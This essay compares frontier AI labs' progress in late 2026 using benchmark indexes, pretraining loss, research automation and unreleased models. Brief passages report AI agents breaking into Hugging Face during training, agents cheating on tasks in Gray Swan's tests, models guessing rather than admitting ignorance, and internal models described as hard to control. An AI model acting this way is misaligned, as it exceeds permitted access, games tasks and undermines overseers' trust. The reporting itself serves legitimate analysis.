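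According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce OpenAI's groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68. He also thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027.

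*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to loss scores that OpenAI measured on unseen material from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The break came as OpenAI's researchers were starting to use agents heavily, so research automation may have caused it. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offered a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw pointed out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that Brockman had described a model finished around March, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI could then apply that backlog of ideas in a few increasingly large training runs, with compute it had previously been unable to use well.

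This fits Mark Chen's admission that OpenAI neglected pretraining. It also fits the individual perplexity scores, where lower is better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that they hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to fall with GPT-5.3. A lab that had neglected one skill would improve quickly once it fixed the problem, with or without AI researchers.

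The two explanations predict different results for 2027. If OpenAI is mainly working through a backlog, the fall in loss should slow once the backlog runs out. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, the fall should continue or speed up. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent pace but nearly three years at the old one, so the next few models should show which explanation is better.

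The measurement may also be unreliable. OpenAI admits that its set of unseen text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons with earlier models.

Even a real fall in loss does not mean an equal gain in ability, because loss leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds, as Kaplan notes. METR researchers wrote on December 5 that loss for OpenAI's models has departed from its earlier trend, while the Epoch Capabilities Index and another capability measure have not departed from theirs. They suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model with better pretraining might therefore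 score little higher if it gains less from reasoning at length. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

### Why faster progress leaves the lag unchanged

Suppose that a lab's rate of progress depends only on how capable its current AI is, and that this relation is the same for both labs:

rate of progress = g(C)

Here C is the capability of the lab's best internal model, and g can be any function, including one that rises steeply because better AI does better research. The second lab then takes exactly as long to get from one level to the next as the first lab did, because self-improvement speeds up both labs equally at any given level. If the second lab starts three months behind, it reaches every later level three months after the leader.

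The gap in capability, by contrast, is roughly the lag multiplied by the current rate of progress, so for a given lag it doubles when progress becomes twice as fast. The record score on Epoch AI's index rose about 14 points in the year to March 2026, from 144.6 to 158.6. The table shows two hypothetical labs, three months apart, that progress at 14 points a year up to a score of 160, at 28 points a year from 160 to 174, and at 56 points a year after that.

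| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 156.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 167 | 160 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | 174 | 167 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 188 | 174 | 14 | 3 |

After nine months the follower is still three months behind, but the gap in capability now equals a year of progress at the original pace. Customers would notice the difference, and the leader's model could do things that the follower's could not. This helps explain why people who measure a lead in months can disagree with people who measure it in capability about whether it is growing.

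The first doubling in the example is realistic. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time labs turned to reasoning models. Since then, a three-month lag has therefore meant a gap in scores nearly twice as large as before.

### Whether one lab has better inputs

The lag does grow if the leader gets more research out of the same level of AI. Suppose both labs have equally capable agents that work ten times as fast as people, but one lab has handed them 60% of its research and the other 40%. The first lab's research then runs 2.2 times as fast as it would without agents, and the second's 1.6 times as fast. Progress that takes the first lab a year takes the second nearly 17 months, so the second lab falls almost five months further behind each year.

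OpenAI may well have had such an advantage in the summer. *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Google was still behind in coding in August, and a lab with weaker coding models has weaker research agents. Gemini 4 has since removed much of that disadvantage. Google can also run agents more cheaply on its own chips, which matters because some researchers' agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day, according to Udinmwen.

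Google has published nothing comparable to OpenAI's task study, so outsiders cannot tell which lab now automates more of its research. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the share of model development done by AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance.

The best outside evidence on automation comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which gave METR unusual access. METR estimated that AI had caused 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had probably already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

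Tadepalli thinks the true share is below 50%. AI that writes experiments quickly makes research compute more valuable, so a lab has a strong incentive to buy more, and the added compute then accounts for part of the speedup. In his model, doubling a lab's labour alone speeds it up by only 46%, while doubling its research compute as well makes it twice as fast. If this is right, research automation favours whichever lab can add the most research compute. OpenAI and Google DeepMind began 2026 with about equal compute and have both been adding it quickly since, so this effect has probably not opened a large gap between them.

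A bigger capability gap could still change the two labs' inputs later. If the leading lab's models win more customers, that lab can afford more chips and more agents. OpenAI depends more on customer revenue than Google DeepMind, which Alphabet funds.

### Whether ideas leak

When the follower learns which ideas worked, it can skip many failed experiments. If it needs eight months for progress that took the leader ten, its lag shrinks by two months. Both labs have reason to expect some of this learning, since people move between them and users can study both labs' models. Each lab has also matched the other's advances much faster since 2021 than it did before.

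Anthropic's index scores suggest that even a major speed-up spreads from one lab to another. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, the speed of progress roughly doubled once at each lab, at OpenAI in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and at Anthropic only in late 2025. If Anthropic sped up because it adopted the same large-scale reinforcement learning a year later, research automation did not cause its speed-up, and OpenAI's advantage lasted only until a rival adopted the method.

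This is a serious objection to crediting AI agents with all of Anthropic's acceleration. But it rests on the timing and shape of two noisy curves, and METR saw internal evidence that an outside commenter could not see. Both causes may have contributed, since a lab with better reasoning models also has better research agents.

Labs are trying to stop such leaks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes rivals could use what it has learned. OpenAI was more open about its pretraining, but a loss curve shows how fast a lab is improving without showing rivals how to do the same.

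Automation could make leaks more or less important. A lab that tests thousands of small ideas with agents may build up more knowledge than a departing researcher can remember, which would protect its lead. But a follower with good agents can test a rumoured idea quickly, so it may need only a hint.

### Whether returns diminish

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three steps. More capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The loop can weaken at any step. Compute might become the bottleneck at the second step, because extra researchers are of little use if they have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

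Davidson argues that labour has already made research roughly twice as fast without compute holding it back. This is evidence against economists who expected a bottleneck almost immediately. A bottleneck could still appear later, which he always found more plausible. Methods that help only in very large training runs would also weaken the loop, since agents cannot discover their value in small experiments. Davidson guesses that this effect is small because labs probably measure algorithmic progress every few months and so already take most of it into account. He has asked labs to publish data that would test this guess.

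Diminishing returns would narrow the gap in capability, but would not by themselves shorten the follower's lag in time, because both labs would slow down at the same level. If progress fell from 14 points a year to 7, a three-month lag would equal about 1.8 points instead of 3.5. The lag itself would shrink only if the leader got stuck at a level it could not pass without something new, such as much more compute or a new kind of network. The follower would then catch up while the leader was still there.

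AI agents may not be able to invent a new kind of network. Hannah Fry raised this with Kavukcuoglu by comparing research to mountain climbing. In her comparison, agents are already good at climbing the mountain they are on, but it is unclear whether they can find a higher one, as researchers did when they moved from older networks to the transformer. Kavukcuoglu believes AI could make such a leap but said he had not yet seen it happen. He also did not know whether self-improvement would keep accelerating or run into diminishing returns.

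His answer is good evidence because he had a strong incentive to advertise his lab's progress. It also fits OpenAI's usage data, which show that its researchers still delegate very little high-level planning to AI. AlphaEvolve needs people to give it a problem and an automatic way to score the answers. No such scoring method exists for a new network design whose advantages appear only at enormous scale.

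The strongest evidence on the other side is that OpenAI used AI to find proofs that experts had sought for decades. Such a system may also be able to find a new training method. But a computer can check a proof, whereas a lab might have to spend millions of dollars to test a new design. Pachocki's avalanche in pretraining is therefore possible, but the mathematical results alone do not make it likely by 2027.

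Safety problems could slow the leading lab before any technical limit does. In July OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August it restricted work on Astra because of the model's hacking ability, and the computing power assigned to Astra-class experiments fell by a further 59% in a week. Researchers offset about 85% of that drop by moving compute to other models, so the restrictions slowed work on OpenAI's best model much more than they slowed its research as a whole.

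Kahn reports that Pachocki expects AI progress to be "increasingly" limited by how confident labs are that they can monitor their models. If each lab pauses when it reaches a given level of danger, the follower will later have to pause too, and the lag will stay about the same. But Pachocki has also proposed common limits on loss and other measurements, which no lab would cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Under such a rule, the follower could keep improving up to the limit while the leader waited there, so a single pause could erase a three-month lead.

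## Measuring the gap between the labs' models

As of early December 2026, OpenAI's best public model is probably up to two months ahead of Google's. Anthropic's is level with OpenAI's or slightly ahead. This estimate is based on two general indexes that combine many tests, and it covers only models that outsiders can test. Google is ahead of OpenAI on some narrower measures.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

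A single benchmark is useful for only a year or two, because models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. For each one, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's overall capability to the score it should get. A simple curve of this kind is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − d)))

Here C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability at which a model gets half marks), and s is how steeply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the known results, so a benchmark counts as hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it.

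Suppose that s is 0.2 and that two models have capabilities of 166 and 174. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 170, they would score 31% and 69%. On one with a difficulty of 130, both would score at least 99.9%, so their scores would be too close to distinguish them. Some famous tests are already too easy in this sense. Latent Space reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model learns unfamiliar interactive environments.

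The units of the index are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it requires results from at least four benchmarks before it scores a model. Because the index calculates all scores together, new results can change an unchanged model's score. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. By October 23, the same two models had 169 and 166, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A comparison of two models should therefore use scores from the same day.

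### From points to months

The record score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, one point equals 26 days of progress and a 5-point gap equals about 4.3 months, slightly less than the lead from a twofold advantage in compute.

Progress has recently been faster. The record rose from 162.5 on June 9, 2026 to 174 on November 9. Part of this rise may come from refitting, since the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from February, also rose from 154.6 to 156. Subtracting that increase leaves a gain of about 10 points in five months, or 24 a year.

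| Gap in points | Months at 14 points a year | Months at 24 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 6.9 | 4.0 |

Claude Fable 5.2 set the index's record of 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also describes them as the index's top two models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October. The 8-point gap between Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra equals about seven months of progress at the older pace and four at the recent one.

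The uncertainty is large. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for leading models in 2026 extend about 3 points each way. If the two models' errors are independent, the margin of error for the gap between them is √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points. The gap could then be about 4 to 12 points, or three to ten months at the older pace. The true range is probably a bit narrower, because the models are scored on many of the same tests and so share some error.

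But this comparison is unfair to Google, because it sets a model from October against one from mid-November. Google released three more Gemini 4 models in between, and Neon has already replaced Argon in the Gemini app, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*.

Neon's score on Epoch AI's index can be estimated roughly from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which puts Argon at 50, Neon at 61 and Fable 5.2 at 65. The 15 points between Argon and Fable 5.2 correspond to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, which would put Neon at about 172. That is 2 points, or one to two months, behind GPT-6.2 Astra. With the same error of 4.2 points, Google could be anywhere from two months ahead to five months behind. The real uncertainty is larger, because the estimate relies on a line through only two models.

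Release dates also give an estimate of the lag, without relying on the average pace. OpenAI passed 166 with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and Google reached it 40 days later, with Argon's public release on October 13. At the older pace, the 3-point gap between those two models would have implied a lag of two and a half months. If Neon is at about 172, OpenAI had passed that level only a day earlier, with GPT-6.2 Astra. Dates can make a lag look too short because labs improve in jumps. For example, OpenAI's public models were well below 166 the day before GPT-6 Astra came out.

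### Who has led since GPT-4

The table shows the top score on Epoch AI's index from March 2023 onward. Scores up to Claude Fable 5 come from Epoch AI's dated list, and later scores come from the updates above.

| From | Lab | Models | Record scores | Days on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 352 |
| February 29, 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 40 |
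| April 9, 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 127.6–128.8 | 72 |
| June 20, 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 84 |
| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 136.6–142.7 | 200 |
| March 31, 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 16 |
| April 16, 2025 | OpenAI | o3 to GPT-5 Pro | 147.1–150.3 | 216 |
| November 18, 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 23 |
| December 11, 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | 155.1–161.7 | 180 |
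| June 9, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | 162.5–164 | 86 |
| September 3, 2026 | OpenAI, later level with Anthropic | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | 166, later 169 | 67 |
| November 9, 2026 | Anthropic, level with OpenAI since November 17 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | 174 | – |

Between March 2023 and November 9, 2026, OpenAI led 81% of the time, Anthropic 16% and Google 3%. Google and OpenAI have traded the lead, but Google has held it for only 39 days in total on this measure.

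Some of these leads are too small to mean much. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8, but the intervals for both models are about 6 points wide. Gemini 3 Pro's 2.8-point lead over GPT-5 Pro is more convincing, though their intervals still overlap. OpenAI also gained from selling "Pro" versions, which use more computing on each answer. Its ordinary GPT-5.2 scored 153.3, almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro.

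Leads have also become shorter. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year, and the next longest lead by a single model, o1's, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that by July 2026 first place had changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. That count includes cases where a lab overtook its own model, so changes between labs were less frequent.

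Google's scores show a slump in 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 154.6 in February and ranked third at release. Google's best new models scored 154.4 in May and 154.1 in July, while the record rose by 6 points. By late November, Gemini 3.1 Pro had fallen to 38th of 240 models (Epoch AI, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*). On the Artificial Analysis index, Google's best model ranked tenth at the start of September (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). Google had given coding lower priority the year before and had never released its large model.

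Google's best model on September 2 was Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 157 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as OpenAI's December 2025 model. Google was therefore almost nine months behind OpenAI on that date. Argon reduced the lag to 40 days.

The four Gemini 4 models have had different results, which people often confuse:

- Argon did not lead either general index, but it guesses less than any other model when it does not know a fact.
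- Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index for about two weeks, until Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it. It came first in four of the nine tests, but not in coding or office work.
- Hydrogen is the faster model in the family, and Google recommends it for writing and testing code that Carbon has planned.
- Neon came third on the Artificial Analysis index in November.

### How the order changes with the measure

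Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines tests of factual knowledge, reasoning, coding and office work, and their weights affect which model ranks first. One of the nine tests, AA-Omniscience, consists of factual questions. According to Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, correct answers on this test make up 10% of the index, and not guessing makes up another 5%.

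The guessing rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. It was 4% for Argon, 11% for Carbon, and 50% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis later measured 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap of 39 percentage points between Carbon and GPT-6 Astra is worth about 2 points on the overall index, twice Neon's lead over Carbon.

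Whether guessing should count this much depends on the use. AA-Omniscience's own score is roughly the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Carbon got 58% right and about 5% wrong, and scored 54. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Given its guessing rate, that implies it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. A student who checks every answer might prefer Opus because it answers more questions correctly, but a company that sends answers to customers without checking them would be safer with Carbon.

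Google does much worse on another measure of honesty. In early December, the security startup Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Evidently, a model can be careful about facts and still take forbidden shortcuts on tasks.

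| Measure | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Ahead of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 174 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 166 (Argon); perhaps 172 (Neon) | OpenAI |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, November | Second (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Third (Neon) | OpenAI |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, October | Below Carbon | Second (Carbon) | Google |
| Guessing rate (lower is better) | 59% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 4% (Argon), 11% (Carbon) | Google |
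| Gray Swan cheating rate (lower is better) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 8.0% (Neon) | OpenAI |

The lead in coding changed quickly. In October Carbon ranked second among coding agents, behind Claude Opus 5.5, which put Google ahead of OpenAI in a field where Google had been weak all year. Lee had found in September that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of Epoch AI's index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167. Both firms' results therefore show that OpenAI is strong in mathematics and relatively weak in coding. Neon later matched the best Claude models on the coding index at about half the cost per task.

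METR measures models in units of time instead. It records how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes in about half of its attempts. When Epoch AI launched its index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of this horizon. By that rule, an 8-point gap means the stronger model can handle tasks about three times as long (2^1.6 ≈ 3), though the rule may have changed. Epoch AI found that progress on its own index sped up in 2024. On METR's measure, progress sped up by 40%, less than half as much.

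METR's measure is a good guide to how much work a person could hand over to a model, but it is less useful for ranking two labs that are within a few months of each other. A doubling is a large step, and METR has few very long tasks to test on because it has to pay people to do them first.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It tests models on complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Import AI (2026) reported July success rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 trailed Opus 4.8 here, although it was about a point ahead on Epoch AI's index. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. This is Anthropic's clearest lead over OpenAI. The July update did not include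 a Gemini model, so the index has been little help in comparing Google with the other two.

Hong gave six top models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its staff. In an earlier round with 11 tasks, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra performed about equally. The models did best on well-defined coding and data analysis and worst where they had to design an informative experiment or interpret results.

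Rankings by user vote reflect qualities that no answer key covers, such as tone, but people also tend to prefer answers that look good. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on the Artificial Analysis index, while LMArena's ranking of agents put Fable 5.1 first by less than the margin of error, according to Improvado.

Artificial Analysis' test of office work, AA-Briefcase, shows that models' presentation can improve much more than their analysis. It uses Elo ratings, which turn the results of pairwise comparisons into points. From Argon to Carbon, Google's rating rose by 293 points for presentation but by only 120 for analytical quality. Neon now leads in presentation, 45 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5. By the standard Elo formula, that lead means winning about 56% of direct comparisons.

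Google reports that Neon ranks first on three tests of business, legal and tax work. According to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026), Neon also ranks second on the Vals Index and on Agent Arena's measure of how well users can steer it. There are so many rankings that, in almost any month, each lab can find one it leads. The general indexes are better for judging the labs' overall position because it is harder to do well on all their tests at once.

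### What makes the scores unreliable

Once a benchmark's questions and answers are on the internet, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then remember answers instead of working them out. Linford (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Tops an AI Ranking With 60% Hidden Tests* that Artificial Analysis responded by moving 60% of its tests out of public view in version 5 of its index. The new version came out on October 27, and Gemini 4 Carbon took first place the next day.

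The change made the index harder to cheat on, but new scores can no longer be compared with earlier ones. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 topped the index with 61 points in the summer. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both newer, tied at 53 in September. Neon scored 61 in November but placed only third. The firm's coding index shifted too. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 62 points in late October to 58 three weeks later, and Carbon fell from 59 to 55.

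Labs can also tune a model to a known benchmark without having seen the answers, for example by training on many similar problems. Epoch AI acknowledges that this can lead it to overestimate some models. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more than others. Heavier tuning raises a model's score on the index without making the model more useful, so a gap of a few points between Google and OpenAI might reflect how heavily each lab tunes to benchmarks.

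Differences in reasoning time probably distort comparisons between the top models more than anything else. A model can usually do better if it reasons for longer, and the lab or the tester decides how long it can reason.

| Model | Intelligence Index v5 | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $26.54 | about 45 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | $6.44 | about 21 minutes |
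| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | $7.76 | about 36 minutes |

The figures for Fable 5.2 are from Artificial Analysis, as reported in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026). Anthropic's model cost four times as much per task as Neon and scored 4 points more. Nobody knows what Neon would score with four times the budget, so we can't tell from this result which model is better at the same cost. More reasoning also does not always help. Artificial Analysis found that on one test of visual documents, Neon scored 33.4% at its second-highest effort setting and 28.0% at the highest.

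Labs choose the tests and the competitors when they publish their own results. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for its own earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That shows progress at OpenAI but doesn't compare its models with Google's. MindStudio, which sells AI tools, pointed out in a critical blog post that OpenAI's chart for ARC-AGI-3 set Astra's 99.9% beside scores from older models tested under less favourable conditions, without the software that preserved Astra's reasoning between steps. Anyone can check this objection against the chart.

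Google also helped create a benchmark, the Multimodal Knowledge Agent test, which Artificial Analysis runs. Neon scored 56% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57%, so helping to design the test did not guarantee Google a win. Still, a lab will naturally design tests around the abilities it has been working on.

Some benchmarks are bad. In October Epoch AI reviewed eight and judged one sound and three flawed. It couldn't judge the other four because too little information about them was public. An index that averages dozens of tests reduces the harm from a few bad ones, but it can't remove an error that most of the tests share, such as a bias toward tasks with short, checkable answers.

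### Models the public cannot use

Even perfect benchmarks would measure only what the labs let people test. In months, the relation between the two kinds of lead is:

internal lead = released lead + OpenAI's unreleased progress − Google's unreleased progress

"Unreleased progress" here means how far a lab's best internal model is ahead of its best public one. Suppose OpenAI's public model is two months ahead of Google's, and OpenAI has five months of unreleased progress. OpenAI's internal lead is then five months if Google has two months of unreleased progress, but only one month if Google has six. Secrecy at both labs therefore makes estimates based on public models less certain, and the true gap could be larger or smaller.

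A lab's release decisions can change the gap. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, from the same series, which scored 168 on Epoch AI's index, one point less than GPT-6 Astra. Astra models are usually stronger than Sol models, so GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have set a new record, and withholding it made Google look closer to OpenAI in October than it was.

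When a model is released in stages, the measured lag depends on which release counts. Google's lag behind GPT-6 Astra was 40 days, or 27 if Argon's first release, to security partners on September 30, is counted. Neon, unlike Argon and Carbon, was available to the public at launch, so outsiders could test it immediately.

The US government also gets early access to some models. Mills reported that Google put Argon through the government's voluntary pre-release process, under which officials can have a model for up to 30 days before release. A month of progress adds 1 to 2 points on Epoch AI's index. If both labs wait equally long, the delay doesn't affect the gap between their released models, but a lab that waits longer looks weaker than it is.

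According to DeepTech深科技, Kavukcuoglu said in November that the gap between Google's internal and public models was large before Argon, then narrowed as new models came out. He added that the internal models might be very different again within two or three months. The dates support his account of a large gap before Argon. Google says its staff had already been using Argon for weeks when it unveiled the model on September 30. At the start of September, Google's best public model was Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was 9 points below Argon, or almost eight months of progress at the older pace.

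Google had not been holding back such a strong model all year. Shao cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google discarded several candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro because they didn't improve enough on the small Flash models. So in early summer, Google's weak public models probably reflected what it had. By September it had a stronger model internally, but outsiders saw no change until Argon came out.

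Axios reported on November 24 that OpenAI and Anthropic both have models far more powerful than their public ones. It said many of their employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and some were discussing whether to keep future models internal. The models had been hard to control in tests. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

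The report is weak evidence that OpenAI's lead over Google is larger in internal models than in released ones. It did not compare OpenAI's internal models with Google's, and employees who are worried about a model may overstate how powerful it is. If labs start keeping their best models to themselves, public rankings will become a less reliable guide to who is ahead. The first lab to stop releasing its best models might fall in the rankings while pulling ahead in research.

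### What outsiders can still infer

A lab must have gained an ability by the time it publishes a discovery that required it. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with an internal model only five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, and used Astra to check the solution. So it probably already had a model it considered better for the hardest part. Google has unreleased systems too, since an internal version of Gemini 4 produced its December proof of a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture.

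Such results are harder to turn into a general ranking. The Navier–Stokes proof took far more copies of the model than any ordinary user could pay for, and a proof in mathematics is weak evidence of how well a model does office work. A lack of discoveries is even weaker evidence of a model's ability, since a lab may have used its best model on unpublished work, such as training the next one.

System cards, the safety documents that labs publish with their models, are more useful for dates. The card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, revealed the model's period of restricted use inside OpenAI. Cards also describe dangerous abilities, especially in hacking, that a lab might leave out of its advertising. But the lab writes the card and usually publishes it only at release, so the public usually doesn't learn about a model while it is still internal.

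Independent evaluators can see more, as METR did at Anthropic. Neither OpenAI nor Google has let an evaluator publish a comparable account of its research speed, or a comparison of the two labs' unreleased models. An evaluator with access to both labs' models could run the same tests on them in the same week and publish only the gap in months, which would reveal little about either lab's methods.

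Until someone does this, later releases are the best evidence of what models a lab had earlier. The November scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Neon suggest that OpenAI's internal models were slightly ahead of Google's in late October, when Carbon was first in the public ranking. The same check for early December will be possible in about March 2027, if both labs are still releasing their best models then.

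## How well past predictions of the leader have done

Confident predictions about which lab will lead have a poor record. Commentators dismissed Google's chances in 2023, wondered in late 2025 whether it was winning, and dismissed its chances again in August 2026. Each judgment mostly reflected the latest models and went out of date about as fast as they did. These failures show which signs of a lab's strength a forecaster can rely on.

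### The forecast of zero

SemiAnalysis published its article on Gemini on August 7, 2026, two days after Google announced that Hassabis would stop running DeepMind. In it, Kan and colleagues wrote that DeepMind was "no longer a frontier lab" and that its odds of reaching the state of the art again had "dropped to zero". They did not expect Gemini 4 to change this. In July they had told clients that Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would probably overtake Google in model quality by the end of the year.

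They cited the loss of researchers, especially from reinforcement learning, and Google's sale of TPUs to Anthropic, but they mostly blamed a slow, bureaucratic and timid culture. They also pointed out that growth in the use of Gemini through Google's own developer tools fell from 60% in the first quarter of 2026 to 38% in the second. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because use grew by 6 billion tokens a minute in both quarters, from 10 billion to 16 billion and then to 22 billion.

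Kan and colleagues also gave the best argument they could think of against their own view. It was that Google's old leadership had little chance of catching up, so replacing it might improve the odds, especially if Google also bought a startup full of good researchers. They rejected this argument because they thought the problem was the culture rather than any particular leader. Google had already bought such a startup, DeepMind, and they did not think that had turned out well.

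A better counter-argument was that Google was already training the next model. On July 22, Pichai had told investors that Gemini 4 was in pretraining with a great deal of compute concentrated on it, and that he wanted to release models almost monthly, according to APPSO's *给Gemini道歉，请自觉排队* (2026). Kan and colleagues thought Google was "coping by hyping up Gemini 4". Their suspicion was understandable, since Google had just failed to deliver Gemini 3.5 Pro. But they treated the reorganisation as a sign that Gemini 4 was going badly, though it was very weak evidence about the model.

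Kilpatrick, who works on Gemini at Google, called the article "such a superficial take". He was right that the team would recover, but he would probably have defended his colleagues anyway, and he gave no date or probability to check.

### What Gemini 4 did and did not refute

Whether the forecast failed depends on what "state of the art" means.

| Test | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
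| A Google model is first on the Artificial Analysis index | Yes, Carbon on October 28 |
| A Google model is first on the Epoch Capabilities Index | No |
| A Google model is the best at coding | No, Carbon came second |
| Google's best model is at or near the top, as a frontier lab's should be | Yes, since October |
| Meta and SpaceXAI have both overtaken Google | No, only OpenAI and Anthropic ranked above Neon in November |

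The Artificial Analysis index is the fairest test, because Kan and colleagues had used that firm's data to place Gemini eighth or ninth. Carbon led by only one or two points, according to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), and held first place for about two weeks. Even this brief lead refutes a forecast that gave Google no chance, though it is consistent with one that gave Google a small chance.

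SemiAnalysis's prediction looks better on Epoch AI's index. In late October, Mantell and Stewart described Argon as the closest Google had come to the frontier since February, but it was still 3 points behind. A prediction that Google would not lead on that index has not yet been proved wrong.

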